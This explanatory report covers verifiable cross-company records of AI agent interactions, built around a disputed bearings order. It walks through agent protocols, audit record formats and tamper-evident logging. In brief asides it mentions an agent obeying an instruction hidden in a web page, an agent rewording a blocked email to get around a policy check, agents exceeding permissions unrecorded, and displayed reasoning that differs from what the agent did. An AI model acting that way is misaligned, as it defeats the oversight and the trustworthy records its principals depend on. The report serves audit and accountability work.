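# Shared Records of AI Agent Interactions as a Basis for Trust Between Organisations

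## What is a shared record of agent interactions, and why would companies want one?

A shared record of agent interactions is evidence, which authorised parties in more than one organisation can obtain and verify, of how AI agents dealt with each other. It covers what the agents told each other, what data they read and changed, and on whose authority they acted. Companies have begun to let software built on large language models negotiate, place orders and assign work. A company dealing with that software then has to decide how far it can rely on what the software did.

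Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent orders 4,000 bearings from a distributor. The distributor's sales agent accepts the order, and the distributor ships the goods and sends an invoice. The manufacturer refuses to pay, saying its agent had permission to collect quotes and nobody authorised a purchase. It can produce a log in which the permission covers only quotes, and the distributor can produce one in which an order with valid credentials arrived at 14:02. Both logs may be accurate, but each company keeps its log on its own computers and could have altered it since, so neither has much reason to accept the other's.

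### Agents, harnesses and logs

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools and act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts through its tools and observes the outcome. The software that runs the loop, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions, such as a database query or an order, and feeds the results back to the model. The harness also usually writes the log, which is the set of entries one system makes about its own events. A record is all the evidence about an interaction, and may join several logs.

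An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The manufacturer is the purchasing agent's principal, and the distributor is the counterparty.

Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages. Two agents may read and write the same file, task board or memory, and this data is called shared state. If the distributor's agent had picked up the order from a stock-planning board that both companies could edit, neither company would have a message to show in the dispute. The coordination history lists the requests, delegations, approvals and results among the agents in sequence. Both companies would need it to find the point at which permission to collect quotes became an order.

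Proposals for shared records often use two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes, so two companies can compare hashes to check whether they hold the same order. Chaining log entries together by their hashes also exposes later edits. A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a key can make but anyone can verify.

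### What the agent protocols keep

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that standardises how an agent uses a tool or data source. Agent2Agent (A2A), another open protocol, which Google released in April 2025, standardises how one agent delegates work to another.

An A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable file that gives its identity, skills, address and login requirements. Another agent, the client, sends it a message, and the receiving agent either answers at once or opens a task with an identifier, a message history and a state such as working, completed or rejected. The designers assumed that each agent would be opaque to the other. Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026), a guide for developers, that the client can access the card, the task and its states, but never the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

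The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* does not require agents to preserve a task's message history, which limits its use as a record. It allows the agent that did the work to purge a finished task, return less history than the client asked for, and let the identifier that groups related tasks expire. The standard software kit keeps tasks in memory by default, so they are lost when the program restarts unless the developer adds durable storage. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare calls this default correct for a sample but wrong for anything a customer uses.

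MCP's maintainers have left even more to the application. In July 2026 they removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now stands alone, so an application that needs to remember earlier calls has to carry that information itself. Developers had asked for the change because it makes servers easier to scale. The maintainers also deprecated the protocol's logging feature, which will keep working for at least twelve months.

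There is also a legal gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for agents, notes that an A2A request carries a message and credentials, but no verifiable reference to the legal instruments under which the requesting agent acts. The distributor's server might therefore hold a completed task and evidence that the client logged in with the manufacturer's credentials, but no record that the agent's authority was limited to quotes. A2A lets an agent pause a task to request a credential or a human approval. But credentials should travel over a separate channel, and the pause itself grants no authority, so even a genuine approval may leave little trace in the task.

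### Accountability, audit and permission

Companies can use a better record to hold someone accountable for what an agent did, audit the agent's conduct, and decide what to let it do next.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish accountability from auditability and auditing, two terms that people often use loosely alongside it. In their example, a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, and drafts and sends an email. A day later, the recipient complains that the email gave away confidential details. The company wants accountability, meaning that an auditor can tell whether the agent broke a policy and, if so, who or what was responsible. The system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing means using that evidence to reconstruct and judge the agent's behaviour. Nian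 and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions and argue that no agent system can be accountable without it.

The distinction matters in practice because a company can commission an audit after an incident but cannot go back and capture evidence that its systems never recorded. However, Nian and colleagues found in controlled experiments that investigators could recover part of the missing information by other means.

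To approve an agent, a company has to predict how it will behave. Reid and colleagues report that many agent projects never get past experimentation because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. Companies usually respond by restricting the agent. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically allowing no more than ten steps before a human intervened. Reid and colleagues raise the alternative of treating the agent more like an apprentice and gathering evidence of its fitness over time. They concede that the analogy is incomplete, since nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable. The evidence would have to come from some record of the agent's past work, and a record that outsiders can check might persuade a company that has never dealt with the agent.

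### Three tiers of governance

How much of this a company can arrange alone depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. It sets all the permissions and controls the whole system, and it can trust the agents because it knows where they came from. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under common rules, which the participants negotiate or a platform operator sets. Open environments have no central authority. Agents meet over public infrastructure, any common standards are voluntary, and distrust is the default. The bearings order falls under federated governance if the two companies have a standing supply agreement that covers their agents, and it takes place in an open environment if the agents found each other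 online with no such agreement.

When a company's agents deal with another organisation's, the company cannot inspect the other side's agents, and the two sides' logs, identity systems and monitoring do not combine by default. It also cannot reverse a commitment on its own once its agent has made one. Reid and colleagues warn that a field labelled "authorised" can mean different things to the two sides. The manufacturer might use it to mean that a budget holder approved the purchase, and the distributor to mean that the credentials were valid.

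Common rules can fix some of this by defining the terms, providing shared logging and naming an arbitrator. They can also settle in advance what happens when each principal insists that its own agent acted correctly. A company that moves on to the open tier gives up that framework too, and has to rely on public infrastructure it does not control.

These boundaries can also exist within a company. Reid and colleagues count any unit of governing authority as an organisation, down to a single team, so two divisions of one business can have the same dispute.

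### How often companies' agents meet

Agents from different companies seem to deal with each other directly only rarely. The most useful evidence comes from Reid and colleagues' consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups, which describe the market in mid-2026. Deliberate coordination among several agents was rare even within one organisation. Most companies ran internal productivity agents whose output someone could review, or customer-facing agents with a narrow task and strict guardrails.

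When agents negotiated with other companies, the other party was usually a person. Pactum's agents negotiate within set parameters with people at Walmart's suppliers. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates by phone and email for operators including DHL and Ryder, and the carriers' negotiators are still mostly people. O'Reilly describes the shipping company Maersk as a pioneer of autonomous negotiation with carriers, while many companies use AI only for research and shortlists.

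Surveys show that agent adoption is growing, but they don't count dealings with another company's agents. *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, a survey by Anthropic, which sells the underlying models, reports that 57% of organisations use agents for multi-stage workflows and 16% for processes that span several teams or functions. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the share of large organisations scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Adoption figures for the protocols don't count these dealings either. More than 150 organisations support A2A, but an organisation can support a protocol without using it. Developers download MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, but a download may serve a purely internal system.

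Some contact already happens less formally. Coding agents that belong to different contributors work on the same open-source codebases, and consumers' personal agents have started using companies' customer services. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues described procurement with an agent on each side as a near-term extension of systems that already work. The market is moving fast, so their account may already understate current practice.

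### When a company's own log is not enough

Many questions about an agent don't need a shared record. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) proposes a test with three conditions for identifying those that do. The test applies to one specific claim at a time. In the bearings dispute, the claim is that the manufacturer had authorised its agent to place this order with this distributor at 14:02.

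The test is whether the claim's validity depends on evidence or authority that more than one organisation controls. Here it does, since the manufacturer controls the permission and the distributor controls the evidence that the order arrived.

It then asks whether someone must verify or act on the claim without letting the party that made the claim control both it and the proof. The distributor had to decide whether to ship, and the manufacturer held everything that could confirm the permission.

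The remaining condition is that people can still check or adjudicate the claim after something goes wrong, such as a system failure, a revoked permission or a conflict between records. The two logs already conflict. If the manufacturer had also withdrawn its agent's permission an hour before the order, the distributor would need proof of the permission's status at 14:02, because its status on the day of the argument would not settle the dispute.

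All three conditions hold, so neither company's log is enough. Li and Xia reach the same conclusion about a similar case, in which a provider must decide whether a customer's agent had authority to use its service for a stated task. The conditions do not all hold for every question about the purchase. For example, the manufacturer can decide from its own log whether the order broke its internal purchasing policy. Other cases are borderline. If an outside auditor receives only part of a trace, whether the conditions hold depends on the purpose of the audit.

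A positive result means the parties need common formats and rules for checking evidence, but not necessarily a central database or a public ledger. Li and Xia developed the test through conceptual analysis, not experiments, and did not check whether independent raters would classify the same claims alike. Almost any contested deal between two companies will meet all three conditions, so the test is probably most useful for identifying which logs a company can keep private.

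### Authenticity, integrity, truth and legal effect

Suppose the distributor produces a digitally signed order containing the words "approved by procurement". Such an order raises several questions that are easy to confuse, and Li and Xia insist on separating them.

An order is authentic if it came from the manufacturer named as its issuer, and it has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was issued. A valid signature establishes both, provided that nobody else had the manufacturer's key.

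A valid signature does not show that a record is true. If an attacker had taken over the manufacturer's harness, or if the agent had followed an instruction hidden in a web page, the false statement about procurement would carry the same valid signature. Li and Xia call this evidence laundering. A signer can also omit an awkward entry or give different accounts to different parties, and each account will pass the signature check. Li and Xia therefore ask for some basis beyond the producer's own signature, such as evidence from an independent source or the counterparty, a challenge procedure that preserves conflicting records, or a qualified assessment that states what the assessor examined and with what limitations. These measures raise confidence in a record but do not give certainty.

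Legal effect is the consequence that the law, a contract or a recognised adjudicator attaches to the record. A supply agreement might bind the manufacturer to any order signed with its key. The distributor could then win the dispute even if nobody in procurement had approved the purchase. Without such a clause, a complete and accurate record of what the two agents did would still not settle who pays for the bearings.

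## What must the record contain for an outsider to reconstruct a decision?

To settle the dispute over the bearings, an arbitrator would have to trace the order back to the person who authorised it, if anyone did. Neither company's log covers the whole path. The arbitrator needs a record that links what the user asked for, how authority passed from one party to the next, which permissions were in force and what the agents did.

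*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a system for making those links. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which of the three agents made the mistake.

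### Four types of record

In this architecture each party records its own acts, so no central observer has to see everything. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types of record.

An interaction record holds what a user and an agent, or two agents, said to each other, including instructions, approvals and refusals. An action record describes something an agent did to another system, such as calling an ordering service. A delegation record shows who gave authority to whom, what the authority covered and what limits applied.

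The remaining type, the authorisation transition record, shows a change in what an agent may do, such as an initial grant, an approval that widens it, a revocation or an expiry. An investigator who replays these records in order can work out an agent's permissions at any past moment.

The draft is inconsistent about who writes action records. Kühlewind and Birkholz assign them to the agent in one passage, but in another they want the records captured at the boundary where the action took effect, which suggests that the service that carried out the action would write them. This matters in a dispute because the agent's account is usually the one in question.

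A few common fields link the records. Each record has its own identifier and a trace identifier shared by all records from the same chain of work. A parent identifier points to the event that led to the recorded one. The record also names the party that acted and the party it acted for, and it can list the whole delegation chain. Agents pass this information with their requests, either in a message header or inside the access token, the credential an agent presents to a service. Nobody has to match the records centrally, but the chain breaks wherever a party drops the identifiers.

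### The bearings order, entry by entry

In the following version of the order, the manufacturer's buyer does approve the purchase. The purchasing agent then passes the job to a sub-agent, an agent that another agent calls on for part of a task. All six entries share one trace identifier.

| Entry | Time | Type | Written by | Contents | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:40 | Interaction | Manufacturer's purchasing system | The buyer asks the purchasing agent for quotes on 4,000 bearings | None |
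| 2 | 13:44 | Action | Distributor's quote service | The purchasing agent requests a quote and receives a price of £8,400 | 1 |
| 3 | 13:55 | Interaction | Manufacturer's purchasing system | The buyer approves an order of up to £10,000 | 2 |
| 4 | 13:56 | Authorisation transition | Manufacturer's permission system | The purchasing agent could only collect quotes; it may now also place orders of up to £10,000, until 15:00 | 3 |
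| 5 | 14:00 | Delegation | Purchasing agent | The sub-agent may place one order with this distributor for up to £9,000, until 14:30 | 4 |
| 6 | 14:02 | Action | Distributor's order service | The sub-agent orders 4,000 bearings for £8,400 | 5 |

The arbitrator can start at entry 6 and follow the parent entries back to the buyer's request. The purchasing agent's authority came from the buyer's approval, the sub-agent's authority was narrower, and neither had expired when the order was placed. The distributor wrote only entries 2 and 6, so it could not have shown this from its own log. Tying the distributor's acceptance to one exact offer would require another mechanism.

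If the record format had no field for the spending limit, entry 3 would show the buyer's approval only as "approved". The arbitrator would still know who approved the order, when they did so and what the bearings cost, but could not tell from the record whether the order stayed within the buyer's limit. Adding more entries in the same format would not supply that information.

Nian and colleagues state this as a general proposition about structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check, such as a rule that a certain tool requires the user's prior approval. Checking a policy against a record returns comply, violate or undecidable. If the record contains at least one step whose recorded fields could help to decide the policy, but all such steps lack the same needed field, the policy is undecidable from that record.

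The omission of a field matters only if the field is missing from every relevant step. If entry 3 had preserved the buyer's words, "up to £10,000", the arbitrator could have taken the limit from there. The field also has to be necessary. A record that the buyer refused the purchase would establish a violation, whatever the limit was.

Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from their definitions. It is useful in practice because it shows that before two companies decide what to log, they have to agree on which rules they will want to check. They cannot make up for a missing field by logging more of everything else.

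### Five conditions for a verdict

The proposition is part of a wider account of what an audit needs. Nian and colleagues write an audit's verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding that the action complied with a policy or violated it, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee that protects the evidence from alteration. Each of their five dimensions of auditability supplies one element of the verdict.

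Action recoverability is the extent to which an outsider can reconstruct from the record what an agent did. A log can include an action without enough detail to reconstruct it, as when it shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data that came back. Nian and colleagues therefore measure separately how many relevant actions appear in the record and how many of the necessary fields survive for each.

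Lifecycle coverage supplies the context for an agent's actions. In the example of the agent that emailed confidential details, the log might show a database query followed by an email. It might omit that a policy check had blocked an earlier version, that the agent had reworded it and tried again, and that a person had approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell a routine email from an attempt to get around the policy.

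If the spending limit is missing from the record, the arbitrator loses policy checkability. For responsibility attribution, the record must contain the whole chain behind an action. If agent A gives a task to agent B, and B uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service, a log of B's call shows that B made it, but not that A started the task or which add-on B chose.

The other four depend on evidence integrity, since an auditor cannot rely on a record that someone may have changed. Nian and colleagues rank integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only storage, entries chained by hashes, and digital signatures.

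A system counts as auditable for a particular set of policies if it reaches thresholds that its deployer sets. A purchasing agent could therefore be auditable for spending limits but not for data protection. Companies that want to rely on each other's records would have to agree on the thresholds as well as the policies. Nian and colleagues also argue that no sixth dimension is needed, because any candidate either reduces to one of the five or, like privacy, constrains the design of the audit. That argument depends on accepting their five-part verdict.

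They compared eleven earlier tools and proposals, and none covered all five dimensions. Lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity were the most neglected, and only two protected their records against undetected changes.

### How practical is a complete record?

Nian and colleagues support their case with separate evidence from before an agent is in use, while it runs, and after something has gone wrong.

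For the first, Nian and colleagues drew on a scan of six open-source agent projects by a program that looks for security flaws in code. The program reported 617 findings, classed 269 of them as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. Nian and colleagues infer that projects with such basic flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. That is plausible, but the scan measured security, and a project can accept unsafe input and still log it completely.

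Aegis is a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the company's policies, and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record of the call and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. This delay is negligible compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond.

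Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But its records cover only the immediate actor and the session, not the full delegation chain. In the bearings case, they would show that the sub-agent placed the order, but not how it got its authority from the buyer.

The remaining experiments concern missing logs. Nian and colleagues used implicit execution tracing, which slightly biases each agent's choice of words as it writes. An auditor with the right keys can use this hidden statistical signal to work out which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens, the small units in which models produce text, to the correct agent. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, attribution fell to 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the baseline methods.

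This method recovers the authorship and order of the passages, but it does not show whether anyone complied with a policy, and it cannot repair an altered record. It also works only if the companies embedded the signals when the agents wrote the text.

### What conversation logs leave out

Many companies would start with an agent's conversation log, since the harness usually keeps one. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for these logs. Kühlewind and Birkholz call this format the main candidate for recording dialogue between users and agents.

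The format has five types of entry: messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. An identifier can link each tool call to its result, and a digital signature can cover the whole record. Every record must name the language model and its provider. It can also name the software that wrote the record, separately from the agent whose conversation the record describes. Birkholz and colleagues based the minimum contents on legal and industry requirements, including those of the EU's AI Act.

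The draft has no entry type for approvals or delegations. A harness could log the buyer's approval as a system event labelled "permission-change", but under the draft each vendor defines its own event labels and their contents, so the distributor's software might not recognise them. The draft also uses the label "user" for input from either a person or another agent further up the chain, so an investigator who found the message "Approved, go ahead" could not tell from the label which had written it. Vendors can add fields to distinguish the two, but these will help a counterparty only if both sides agree on what the fields mean.

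Failed attempts are also easy to leave out of a record. Nian and colleagues report that current traces often omit or poorly represent errors, retries, approvals and handoffs. If the sub-agent had first tried to order £12,000 worth of bearings and the manufacturer's harness had blocked it, the distributor would have seen only the later order for £8,400. A blocked order never takes effect at the distributor, so an action record might miss it too. The record therefore needs an entry for the refusal.

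Even a log with no refusals is hard to interpret. It may mean that the agent never exceeded its permission, or that nobody recorded when it did. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase of a task so that gaps become visible, but they treat this as an unsolved measurement problem.

Another omission is shared state. Nian and colleagues point out that a trace shows what each step did but not what it relied on. Suppose the purchasing agent read the stock-planning board at 13:39, when it showed a shortage of 4,000 bearings, and a warehouse manager corrected the figure to 400 ten minutes later. An auditor who opened the board the next day would conclude that the agent had ordered ten times as many bearings as needed. The record should identify the version of the board that the agent read, and someone has to keep that version, because a hash can confirm that an old copy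 is genuine but cannot recreate a lost one.

For agents that write software, Birkholz and colleagues provide optional fields for the exact version of the code the agent was working on. They provide no equivalent field for a task board or a common memory, although a harness could add one.

The record also needs more than the model's name to identify the agent. A company can keep the same model but change the agent's instructions, tools or harness, and the agent may then behave differently. Birkholz and colleagues make the harness's name and version optional and suggest logging configuration changes as system events. If the distributor rewrote its sales agent's instructions on Tuesday and logged only the model, an outsider could not tell from the record that Monday's agent differed from Tuesday's. Even with complete version details, running the agent again might not produce the same answer,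 so the record has to preserve what the agent wrote.

The reasoning entries in a record may not explain why an agent acted. Some agents don't expose their reasoning, and some model providers encrypt it. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that the reasoning an agent displays may differ from the process that produced its actions. An outsider can therefore hope to establish what the agent received, what it was permitted to do and what it did, but should treat its stated reasons with more caution.

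### Joining the records of several companies

Each company will hold only part of this evidence. Reid and colleagues describe a design in which every organisation signs its own segment of the record and a common identity layer joins the segments. Without that layer, the manufacturer might list the sub-agent under an internal number while the distributor lists it under the credential it presented, and an outsider could not reliably show that both entries refer to the same agent.

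The two companies need a shared vocabulary as well as shared identities. Kühlewind and Birkholz ask that the record of any handover between organisations be complete enough for an auditor on either side to understand without access to the other side's systems. For the bearings order, the word "authorised" would not be enough. The distributor would also need to see the £9,000 limit and the expiry time in a form it could interpret. A separate IETF draft proposes carrying Birkholz and colleagues' records inside vCon, a conversation format that already has a common way of identifying the parties.

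Engineers already have tools for following a request through several systems. W3C Trace Context is a web standard for passing a trace identifier from one service to the next, and OpenTelemetry is an open-source set of tools and conventions for collecting the resulting traces. MCP requests can carry the same identifiers in their metadata, so a developer can follow a task from an agent to the tool it called and on to a database.

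Such a trace could show that the sub-agent's order followed the purchasing agent's quote request, but not that the buyer's approval had changed the purchasing agent's permission in between. Kühlewind and Birkholz consider Trace Context a possible basis for their architecture, but say it would need extending to cover identity, delegation and the state of authorisation. Engineers often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. Sampling is reasonable for finding slow servers, but it could discard the order that the companies later dispute.

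### The proposed IETF working group

No agreed standard yet joins these pieces. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF to hold a session aimed at forming a working group to define common audit records and a way to pass the linking information between organisations (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The IETF declined on 6 July, and the public history of the request doesn't include a reason.

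The refusal was probably not due to a lack of interest in agents. The IETF (2026) held five sessions on possible new work at its Vienna meeting later that month, three of them on communication and coordination among AI agents. One was about how agents find each other, another about gateways they collaborate through, and the third about which parts of the competing agent protocols need a standard.

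After the refusal, Birkholz and colleagues published a new version of their format on 31 August, and Kühlewind and Birkholz updated their architecture on 7 September. Both remained individual drafts, which the IETF had not adopted. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe their field names as placeholders and have not settled how to transmit the linking information. For now, the manufacturer and the distributor would have to write the fields they need into their supply agreement.

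## How can each party check that the record has not been changed?

Even if the manufacturer and the distributor have agreed on the fields and each has logged its side of the bearings order in full, the arbitrator still needs to know that neither company edited its log after the argument began. Cryptography can reveal such edits if some trace of the log's earlier state is outside the control of the company that keeps it. The available designs differ mainly in who holds that trace.

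### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the hash of the entry before it. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe a system for holding networked computers to account, which computes the hash of entry k as follows:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

H is the hash function, ‖ joins pieces of data end to end, and s, t and c are the entry's sequence number, type and contents. The chain starts from a fixed value that everyone knows.

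The table shows three entries from the manufacturer's log before and after someone lowers the buyer's limit in entry 1 from £10,000 to £1,000. The hashes are fictional and have four characters each, whereas those from the common SHA-256 function have 64.

| Entry | Contents | Hash before the edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The buyer approves an order of up to £10,000 (now £1,000) | 4c1e | 71fa |
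| 2 | The purchasing agent may place orders of up to £10,000 | 9b07 | 30b8 |
| 3 | The sub-agent may place one order of up to £9,000 | e25d | a66c |

Only the contents of entry 1 changed, but all three hashes differ from the originals. An investigator who recomputes the hash of entry 1 gets 71fa, finds 4c1e in the log and knows that someone altered the entry. If the editor replaces that hash too, the mismatch moves to entry 2, and replacing the hash of entry 2 moves it to entry 3.

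A hash chain can miss changes to its last entry, because no later entry depends on it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 agent actions. Their hash chain exposed the changes at nine positions but missed those at the end of the log.

A hash also protects only the fields it covers. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for its agent governance toolkit, leaves the approver's identity and the policy version out of the hash. Someone could replace the approver's name on an order, and the chain would still pass verification. Microsoft warns users not to rely on these fields to detect tampering and plans to cover them in the next version.

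### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the end of a hash chain, the distributor needs data from every later entry. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains, makes this check much shorter.

In a log of eight entries with hashes h1 to h8, the operator hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and computes h34, h56 and h78 in the same way. It then hashes these in pairs to get h1234 and h5678, and hashes those two together to get a single hash called the root, which changes if any entry changes.

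Suppose the distributor has the root and wants proof that the log contains entry 6. The operator sends it the entry and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The distributor then does the following:

1. It hashes entry 6 to get h6, and combines h5 with h6 to get h56.
2. It combines h56 with h78 to get h5678.
3. It combines h1234 with h5678 to get a root, and compares this with the root it already had.

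If the two roots match, the entry is in the log. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2012) defines this inclusion proof as the list of additional hashes a verifier needs to compute the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 2²⁰ entries (just over a million) contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The distributor can check the proof without seeing the other entries.

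A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains an earlier one unchanged. Suppose the distributor saved the root, h1234, when the log had four entries. Once the log has eight entries, the operator sends h5678, and the distributor hashes the two together and checks that the result matches the new root. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, the result would not match. Proofs for other log sizes usually need a few more hashes.

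### What a lone operator can still do

Anyone can compute a hash, so the manufacturer could edit entry 1, recalculate the hashes from there on and present a consistent chain. It could rebuild a Merkle tree in the same way. Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype takes about 48 microseconds to record an entry, and at that speed, rebuilding a chain of 100,000 entries would take about five seconds.

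A signature doesn't prevent the manufacturer from changing the record if the manufacturer holds the key, because it can sign the new version too. Keita and Homan (2026) address the same problem in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, where researchers control the logs of their own experiments. They argue that an independent service should hold the signing key.

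The manufacturer could also keep two logs, showing the distributor one in which the buyer approved the order and its own auditor another in which the buyer refused. Each log's chain would be valid on its own. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree exposed any of these forks until the verifier could compare the log with a commitment held elsewhere.

Suppose instead that the manufacturer signed the hash e25d and gave it to the distributor at 14:02. The manufacturer can still rebuild its log, but the new chain will not contain e25d, and the distributor holds the manufacturer's signature proving that the old chain did.

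The signed hash doesn't prove when the manufacturer signed it, because the manufacturer can enter any time it likes. To prove that the hash existed by a certain time, the manufacturer can send it to a timestamping authority, an outside service that signs the hash together with its time of arrival. The authority receives only the hash, so it learns nothing about the order. But the manufacturer could obtain timestamps for two conflicting logs, so someone still has to compare what different parties received.

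### Receipts and witnesses in PeerReview

PeerReview provides a procedure for this comparison. If both companies used it, the manufacturer's system would log the order before sending it. It would send the order with the previous hash from its log, the new entry's sequence number, and a signature covering that number and the new entry's hash. The distributor's system would then compute the new hash and check the signature. If the signature was invalid, it would discard the message. Otherwise, it would log the order and return an acknowledgement with a signed hash from its own log.

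Each company now has a receipt that commits the other to everything in its log up to that moment. Neither can invent an incoming message, because the entry for a received message must include the sender's signed hash.

Witnesses look for forked logs. A witness is another participant assigned to check a particular computer. Everyone who receives signed hashes from the manufacturer forwards them to the manufacturer's witnesses. A witness takes the earliest and latest of these hashes and asks the manufacturer for all the entries between them. Entries from a single log form a chain that passes through every signed hash the witness holds, and the manufacturer cannot produce such a chain if there are two logs.

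Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a server with ten units of storage that promises eight to one client and five to another. It could keep a separate log for each client, and each log would look correct until someone compared the two.

The witnesses also replay the logged inputs through a reference copy of the software and compare its outputs with those in the log. If a computer doesn't acknowledge a message or provide its log, the others mark it as suspected until it responds. A missing response doesn't prove misconduct, because a slow connection may have caused it.

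PeerReview guarantees completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that if a computer breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct participant, every correct participant will eventually have proof against a faulty computer or suspect one permanently. This faulty computer may be an accomplice that passed on the effects, rather than the one that first broke the protocol. A computer that never acknowledges a message also ends up under permanent suspicion. Accuracy means that no correct participant ever has proof against another correct participant or suspects it permanently.

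The guarantees depend on six assumptions:

- The software is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs.
- Messages between correct computers eventually arrive if the sender keeps trying.
- The hash function is secure.
- Each computer has a signing key bound to its identity, and nobody can forge its signature.
- Witnesses can obtain a reference copy of the software.
- For every computer, either it or at least one of its witnesses is correct.

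Language models usually violate the assumption of determinism, so a witness that reran the sub-agent might get a different order even though nothing had gone wrong. But the receipts and the search for forks don't depend on replay. Haeberlen and colleagues also suggest that auditors could check some records directly against a specification instead of replaying them. For the bearings order, a witness could check that the price stayed within the £9,000 limit.

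If the assumption about witnesses fails, PeerReview can miss faults, but it still won't produce proof against a correct computer. The manufacturer and the distributor could act as each other's witnesses, which would protect either one from a dishonest partner but would not protect an insurer if they colluded.

PeerReview added about 1.5 milliseconds to a request on 2007 hardware, mostly for signatures. With two witnesses per file server, capacity fell to about a third, because each server also had to recheck two others' work. Postponing those checks to quiet periods recovered almost all of the lost capacity for short bursts of requests. In an email system with five witnesses per computer, average traffic rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. The traffic needed for the full guarantee grows with the square of the number of computers, which limits the system to hundreds of computers unless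 the operators accept a small chance of missing a fault.

### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency applies similar ideas across the public web. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that the site's key belongs to the bank's domain. An authority that makes a mistake or is taken over by an intruder can vouch for an impostor.

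In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe public logs that list certificates as authorities issue them, so that anyone can audit both the authorities and the logs. They hope that browsers will eventually refuse unlogged certificates, which would in effect force authorities to log every certificate they issue.

Operators of transparency logs use Merkle trees to prove that an entry is present and that earlier entries are unchanged. An operator can give someone who submits a certificate a signed timestamp straight away and add the certificate to the tree later. Under the IETF's draft *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and failure to supply one is evidence against the operator.

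In September 2015, Google discovered through the logs that Symantec's Thawte brand had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Further searches turned up many more improper certificates, and Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

The logs have also failed. In 2020, intruders broke into a system that held the signing key for CT2, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert. In 2021, one wrong bit corrupted a hash in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. DigiCert had already signed a root that included the error, so the published entries could never reproduce that root. Outsiders could see that the log was broken, even though nobody had acted dishonestly.

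A website therefore usually relies on more than one log. The IETF notes that browser policies under the current system often require two or more signed timestamps per certificate. Its draft for a successor design, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), would build logging into the issuing of certificates. Each authority would log everything it issued, and outside cosigners would check the log and add their own signatures.

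The precedent applies only partly to agents. Browser makers can reject an unlogged certificate, and domain owners have a reason to search public logs for their own names. Nobody is in a position to reject unlogged orders between companies' agents, and few companies would publish their orders. They could publish just the hashes instead, but then outsiders could check only that the log was consistent, and the companies involved would have to spot suspicious orders themselves.

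### Which evidence settles which dispute

Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, built a prototype that bundles the evidence for each message so that an arbitrator can check it years later without access to either company's systems. Each bundle holds the message, the sender's signature, an inclusion proof and a signed root. It can also hold a witness's signature, a consistency proof, the delegation chain and a receipt.

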